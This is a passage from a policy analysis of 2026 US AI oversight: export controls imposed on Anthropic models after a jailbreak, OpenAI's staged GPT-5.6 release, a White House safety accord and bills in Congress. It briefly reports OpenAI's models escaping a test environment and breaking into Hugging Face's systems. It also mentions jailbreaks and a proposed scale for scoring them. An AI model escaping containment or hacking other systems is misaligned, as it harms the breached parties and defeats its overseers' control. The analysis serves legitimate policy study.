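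BIS had held that this sort of remote use is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, it treated the use of software over the internet as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. The Harvard Law Review Blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself "release" it.

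The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access to the model starts to look like a release. The essay responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation may well be the more serious threat, which would be a reason for BIS to amend the rule, but it does not show that the existing rule already covers prompts.

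Rozenshtein offers another theory, that some individual answers are controlled technology. If Heron writes attack code that someone needs to build or use a controlled hacking tool, the code might itself be an export. This theory could support a ban on certain answers, but the letter also barred foreigners from making harmless requests, such as asking for help with a wedding speech. To justify that, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

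| What Larkfield does with Heron | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a company in India | Almost certainly, if the weights are controlled technology |
| Lets a Canadian engineer in California copy the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Answers an ordinary question from a user in Toronto | Probably not, on BIS's past reading |
| Gives a user in Toronto working attack code | Arguable, if the code is itself controlled technology |

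The letter's case was therefore strongest for controlling model weights, which mattered least to customers. A control limited to weights would have left the public service running, but it might have denied access to foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar argument in a post that Gizmodo quoted. He wrote that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that an administration worried about dangerous models should ask Congress for a law.

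No court has ruled on the dispute. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive thrown out (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### An order without interagency review

The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export license applications. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no such review took place before the Anthropic letter and that none was required, because is-informed letters follow a different process (S&P Global (2026)). He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the alarm, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

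Kessler's answer is probably right for the military intelligence regulation but less convincing for section 4817. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans had already asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions, including who could restore access, by what standard, and whether other public models had the same ability. If Commerce needed section 4817 to support the order, it has to explain why it could skip the process. If it relied on the regulation alone, it needed evidence of a military intelligence risk broad enough to cover users in Britain and Japan.

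### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were down, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the request was due to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and did not reflect a stricter approach by the government.

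On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners. Its strongest version, Sol, had not reached the "critical" level for hacking under the company's own safety policy. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one. OpenAI still thought a phased release made sense given the uncertainty, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company called the preview a short-term step toward wider availability.

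Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. OpenAI said in its post only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government first had to clear customers, but they also described a looser process in which OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback.

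CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light for a broad launch, which followed two days later. A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

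Sam Altman sounded fairly content by then. He told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but didn't say what they were. He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

### Whether either case was licensing

The two cases look quite different when set against the elements of a license:

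| Element | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | Yes, for access by any foreign person, starting three days after launch | Not in law, but OpenAI waited for officials before the wide release |
| Power to refuse | Yes, Commerce could deny an application | Not in law; officials could object to customers or ask for more time |
| Power to withdraw | Yes, Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms | Not in law, though Commerce could have tried a letter like Anthropic's |
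| Penalty | Criminal and civil | None announced |

All four elements were present in the Anthropic case. Commerce called its requirement a license, and for foreign users it formally was one, provided the letter was lawful. For Americans, the licensing was de facto. Commerce never claimed the power to stop them from using Fable 5, but they couldn't use it for 18 days because no lab could quickly separate them from other users. Any similar letter to a lab with a mass-market product would probably have the same effect. The main difference from the licensing plans of 2023 and 2024 is that Anthropic did not need permission to launch, so the order worked more like a recall followed by a license.

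None of the four elements was legally present in the OpenAI case. Whether the request worked like a license depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, which nobody outside the government knows. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But it agreed to the limited preview while its main competitor's best models were offline by government order, and any sensible company would have taken that into account.

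Kessler's July testimony supports the critics. Representative Ami Bera of California asked how the government could make the next lab come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order. This amounts to a penalty for refusing to volunteer, even if nobody had threatened OpenAI with it in June.

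### The critics' case and the administration's

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for the term "de facto licensing" in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one," citing the export controls, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the unpublished August framework. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the Anthropic order is an implicit threat behind every later request.

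Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but he objects to unchecked power. He points out that under secret rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. They could also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but they show why secrecy matters more here than in most technical regulation. Conner was still using the term in Lawfare in October.

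In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Dean Ball calls the June order an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Ball worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and helped write the 2025 AI Action Plan. He is most troubled that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", apparently including the administration. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, similarly complained of an "almost vibes-based system", and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so never hired the experts they now needed (PYMNTS).

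Ball also argues, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that labs recover their investment in the few months before competitors catch up, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve a hundred approved customers. If Heron earned most of its profit in its first 120 days, an 18-day shutdown would take up 15% of that time. A lab could survive one such shutdown, but would find it hard to plan if one might happen with every model.

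The administration's defense begins with the June order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, which the White House official cited when denying that OpenAI had received a green light. The disclaimer does not limit export controls, so it is a stronger response to the claim that the order itself created a licensing system than to Conner's claim about the administration's conduct as a whole.

The short duration of both episodes is a stronger point in the government's favor. Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days, and GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to general release in 13. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, cited the speed of the work on Mythos as proof that the department could protect security without giving up American leadership in AI. As of early December 2026, Commerce was also not publicly known to have sent another lab such a letter, which is hard to reconcile with a standing requirement.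 However, both episodes ended only when officials were satisfied, and requiring approval is a form of licensing even when the approval comes quickly.

On the whole, "de facto licensing" accurately describes what happened to Anthropic, but the term is too strong if it implies a settled system. The government has shown that it can block a model and has told companies that it might do so again, but it has not published the conditions under which it would. Companies therefore have good reason to ask first, though they have more room to refuse than they would under an actual licensing law.

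### The safeguards that were missing

A licensing statute would normally set out the grounds for refusal, require the agency to give reasons, set a deadline and let the company appeal. Anthropic had few of these protections. The letter included instructions for applying for a license through BIS's online system, but it was in effect "until further notice", and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence about the jailbreak. It is disputed whether the company had a fair chance to fix the problem beforehand, since Sacks says officials asked it to do so first.

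Anthropic could have sued, but its legal grounds would have been limited. Congress exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. A lawsuit would also have taken far longer than the talks did. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had accepted a request and there was no formal decision to appeal.

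The lack of agreed criteria was partly a technical problem, as there was no common way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
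- how easily someone could discover it

The technique would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate. Companies benefit from a scale that makes most jailbreaks look minor, so a government that adopted this scale would need to set the scores itself. Even so, a published scale would have forced Commerce and Anthropic to argue about the same facts.

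A statute could also give officials milder options. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government resorts to emergency export controls and private pressure because it has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies. If testers got past Heron's safeguards, for example, a regulator might give Larkfield three days to repair them, then order it to disable the affected function, and order it to withdraw the whole model only if that failed.

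The best reason to do without such procedures is urgency, since attackers could exploit a serious jailbreak while lawyers argued about notice. A law could let officials act first and justify their decision within days. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic protested the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. According to SmarterX, Ball would have government-certified auditors check each lab against its own published safety framework, with no approval of individual models. His plan would give labs more certainty but might be too slow to address a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale.

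BIS could supply some of the missing rules without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control, with technical thresholds, in a category that export law reserves for newly identified technologies, so that every lab would know which models concern the government. The bureau issued a general rule on remote access in November 2026, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). That rule covers chips and servers, but does not settle whether a lab exports its model when the model answers a foreign customer's questions.

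## The 2026 White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, after a summer of export controls and private requests, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. With it, the Trump administration returned to Biden's initial method of relying on company promises. Each company is supposed to monitor its own models, hire an outside auditor and report to its board, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. Several bills in Congress would go further, and a few come close to licensing, but Congress had enacted none of them by early December.

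### What led to the accord

The accord followed what Basu called the "most alarming run" of AI safety failures so far. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the break-in. Executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

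Some lab leaders, most prominently Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were also calling for slower development. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that these talks had begun before that month's alarm, in response to Demis Hassabis's July proposal.

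### Four layers of control

The one-page document is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The fullest account of the text is a news agency report, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). If Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, had signed, it would be expected to set up four layers:

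1. **Internal controls.** Larkfield monitors Heron's capabilities and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that Heron does not hack into other systems.
2. **An internal review team.** The team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems, and it has the authority to do so.
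3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organization assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both groups of reviewers, and make sure that Larkfield acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

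The accord states that companies "should implement" the four layers, which on its own is closer to advice than to a promise, so news reports that it "mandates" them are too strong. But its closing sentence adds that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a signatory that never hired an auditor would clearly be breaking its commitment.

The accord does not name an enforcer. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, and Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC may have the best chance of acting on a broken promise, though, because its deception cases depend on what companies tell consumers. The signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. That makes the accord a little easier for the FTC to use than the 2023 pledges, although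 a company's lawyers could cite the word "should" in its defense.

The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The 2023 text was firmer, describing its promises as a first step toward binding obligations.

### A design borrowed from financial auditing

The four layers closely resemble the checks that American law places on public companies' accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers to assess their companies' financial controls and a committee of independent directors to hire and oversee the outside auditor. It also created a regulator to set auditing standards and inspect audit firms, limited the consulting work that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false financial reports. The accord has a similar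 committee and auditor but no equivalent of the regulator, the limits on consulting or the criminal penalties.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Accountants use detailed common rules, so two auditors should reach similar conclusions about the same company. The accord's auditors will check whether a lab's controls work as the lab itself intended. If Larkfield's rules call for one day of hacking tests, an auditor can confirm that the tests lasted a day, even if a week of testing would have shown that Heron can break into hospital networks.

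### How the accord differs from the 2023 commitments

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, sixteen by July 2024 | Six |
| Subject | Eight topics, from red-teaming to watermarks and research | Monitoring of frontier models, and who checks it |
| When it applies | Mostly to new models above a set level of capability | During training and deployment |
| Outside verification | Outside experts help test models, but nobody checks the promises | An auditor or evaluator checks the controls, but nobody checks the auditor |
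| Public disclosure | A safety report for each significant new release in scope | None required |
| Deadlines | None | None in the text; the companies agreed on dates in December |

The accord drops watermarking, bug bounties and research on bias, but it covers models that are still in training, whereas the 2023 red-teaming promise applied only to major public releases. This is an improvement, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing.

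The accord is also more precise than the 2023 text about who is responsible, since anyone can ask a lab to name its auditor and the members of its board committee. But it leaves the choice of tests to each company, while the 2023 text listed five areas that red teams had to cover, including whether a model could copy itself.

The accord is clearly weaker than the 2023 commitments on disclosure. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories because the companies published enough to judge, and had promised to publish some of it. A researcher trying to score the accord's signatories might be able to confirm that Larkfield has a board committee, but not what the auditor told the committee or whether Larkfield acted on it.

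All the signatories except xAI had also signed the 2023 voluntary commitments, and the accord does not release them from those commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the accord, although both develop their own models and supply computing power to other labs.

### The deadlines of December 2026

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Clayton has relevant experience because during Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the regulator of audit firms. One of his vice chairs,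 Andrew Ferguson, also heads the FTC, so he is working with Anthropic and OpenAI on their promises while his agency investigates them.

On December 3, the White House published dates that the task force had agreed on with the six companies. The list now names SpaceX, which owns xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out five commitments:

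- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Outsiders can check the first group fairly easily. The roadmap is the only item on the list that companies have to announce, so it will provide the first public evidence of how seriously each company takes the accord.

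The accord sets no deadline for the most important step. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and as Stan points out, the accord doesn't say when the auditors must finish their work. The board meeting is only a goal. Each company also appears to set its own "minimum internal standards," so there could be six different minimums.

The deadline for auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor could usefully spend that month learning how a lab works. But if Larkfield asks its auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later judge its own work, a conflict that Sarbanes-Oxley is meant to prevent in financial audits.

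### Arguments for relying on the accord

The accord's main advantage is speed. Its first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, whereas Biden's Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose its reporting rule and never finished it. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Amodei used the same words, so not all of its signatories treat it as final. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

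Supporters also argue that the labs understand their models better than officials do. Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. The labs do employ most of the experts, which is a good reason to let them design the detailed controls. It is a weaker reason to leave out a regulator, since the accord relies on outside auditors being able to understand the models well enough to check them.

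The accord could also have helped in a case like OpenAI's. If an executive dismisses a security warning, the internal team can take it to independent directors, who have less at stake in a product launch. How much this helps depends on how independent the directors are. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can choose the directors who are meant to supervise him.

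The administration's broader argument is that regulation would slow American companies while China catches up. Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Without an agreement with China, an American lab that delays a model has no assurance that a Chinese competitor will do the same.

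That is a serious argument against long waits before release, but it doesn't explain why the accord leaves out disclosure and penalties. An auditor's report would not delay Heron if Larkfield published a summary afterward.

### Arguments against relying on it

The companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that wants Larkfield's business next year has a reason not to embarrass it this year, particularly if there are only six large customers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a "giant loophole", under the heading "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is a good one. Public companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law addresses this conflict of interest by requiring those auditors to undergo inspections and follow published rules.

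*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes independent examiners who work inside AI companies, much as federal examiners work inside large banks and nuclear plants. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies would first have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required safeguards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs.

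This would fix the accord's lack of a common standard, since an examiner could check Larkfield against rules that Larkfield didn't write. But the examiner would have too few good tests, as a licensing agency would, especially for loss of control.

Other critics would rely more on the courts. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the risks would fall only with "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between labs. A class action in California already accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer crime law in the Hugging Face break-in, and argues that the company is responsible even though its models acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A large judgment could change the labs' behavior more than the accord does, but it would come years after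 the damage.

### The antitrust risk

Competitors who agree on safety measures may break antitrust law. On September 18, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers alleged the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

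The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Larkfield takes little legal risk by hiring an auditor or publishing its test methods. It takes much more risk if it agrees with a rival that neither will release a more powerful model before June, because customers then lose the benefit of competition between the two companies. The risk from the companies' regular meetings on safety standards is somewhere in between, depending on what they agree to.

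Good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A president's encouragement may not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about and tolerated it.

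The subscribers still have a difficult case to make. They have to show an actual agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are not enough. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. But a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused, so even a weak suit can make lawyers cautious about the meetings the accord calls for.

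The government could reduce this risk by using Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that officials have approved for national defense purposes. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Trump administration used Section 708 in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate the distribution of medical equipment during the pandemic. The published account of the accord does not mention the section.

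### The bills since 2025

The bills in Congress range from rights to sue to powers close to licensing. The most useful question about each is what would happen if Larkfield finished Heron and the government said nothing. Under a licensing system, Larkfield would have to keep waiting for approval.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the accord. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement. Developers of these models would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile countries.

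A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. In an earlier example, a three-month delay cost Larkfield $500 million in sales, or about $5.6 million a day. At the minimum fine, breaking the law would be cheaper for Larkfield than withdrawing Heron, so the fine would need to be well above the minimum to deter it.

Like a license, the bill would forbid deployment without compliance, but a developer would comply just by taking part in the tests, which have no passing score. Larkfield could therefore release Heron after a bad result. The program would also help the department plan permanent federal oversight, including possible nationalization if AI far beyond human ability seemed likely to arrive. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill is a considerable retreat from the licensing outline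 the same two senators published in 2023.

**Warner's AI Safety Board bill.** Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a board that would get access to models 45 days before release. Trump's voluntary framework allows access up to 30 days before trusted partners receive a model. If Larkfield planned to give Heron to partners on March 1 and to the public on March 31, Warner's period would begin on February 14 and Trump's as early as January 30. More importantly, companies can decline to take part in Trump's framework. Compulsory access would amount to licensing only if the company also had to wait for the board's approval.

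Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked the bill on the day of the accord. Its sponsor had sought to pass it without a recorded vote, which any one senator can prevent by objecting, so the outcome does not show how a majority would have voted.

The kill-switch bills concern a developer's ability to shut a model down. Such a requirement would govern how Larkfield builds and runs a model, but Larkfield would not need permission to release one. If officials could order Larkfield to use the switch, they could withdraw a model, which is half of what a licensing agency can do. A kill switch suits models that stay on a company's servers but would not work for an open model such as Larkfield's Kestrel.

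A Senate draft comes closer to licensing by combining a duty of care with a power to block models. Blocking a model is still different from refusing it a license. Companies planning a large merger, for example, must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials ask for more information or sue. If the blocking power worked this way, the government would have to act to stop a model, whereas under licensing the company would have to persuade the government to approve it. The practical difference could be small if labs would rather negotiate than risk an order to stop.

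OpenAI backed another measure, the FRONTIER Act, in September 2026. Rubio-Licht saw this as one sign that the industry was looking for new forms of accountability. OpenAI's support for the act does not mean that the company has returned to Altman's 2023 licensing idea, which its June plan had dropped.

Other bills would leave release decisions entirely to the companies. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue their developers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, would protect employees who report security weaknesses or violations of the law. It could be especially useful alongside the accord, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that an auditor's warning led to no action. Cruz's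 SANDBOX Act would instead let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that hinder AI products.

| Proposal | What a developer would have to do | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Join a federal testing program | Only if the developer does not comply |
| Warner's bill | Give a safety board access 45 days before release | Access alone would not allow it |
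| Kill-switch bills | Be able to shut a model down | Not in advance |
| Senate draft | Take reasonable care | Yes, by blocking the model |
| AI LEAD Act | Pay for harm caused by a defective system | No |

### Congress after the midterm elections

House members proposed their own plans in November 2026, but they had little time left. Speaker Mike Johnson had said in September that technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of the House's 2024 AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". One obstacle is that many Republicans want a federal law to override state AI rules and many Democrats do not.

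In the November midterms, voters chose a new House and about a third of the Senate. Every bill that has not become law expires when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, three days after the first deadlines under the accord. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but committees have to start over.

Trump can still veto bills after the elections. He opposes federal AI legislation, according to Duball, and supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. He could change his mind, as he did on pre-release model testing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Whether the companies meet their January 31 deadline may also affect the debate, since missing it would give supporters of a binding law a simple example. Until a law passes, the six companies can change or abandon their commitments under the accord without anyone's approval.
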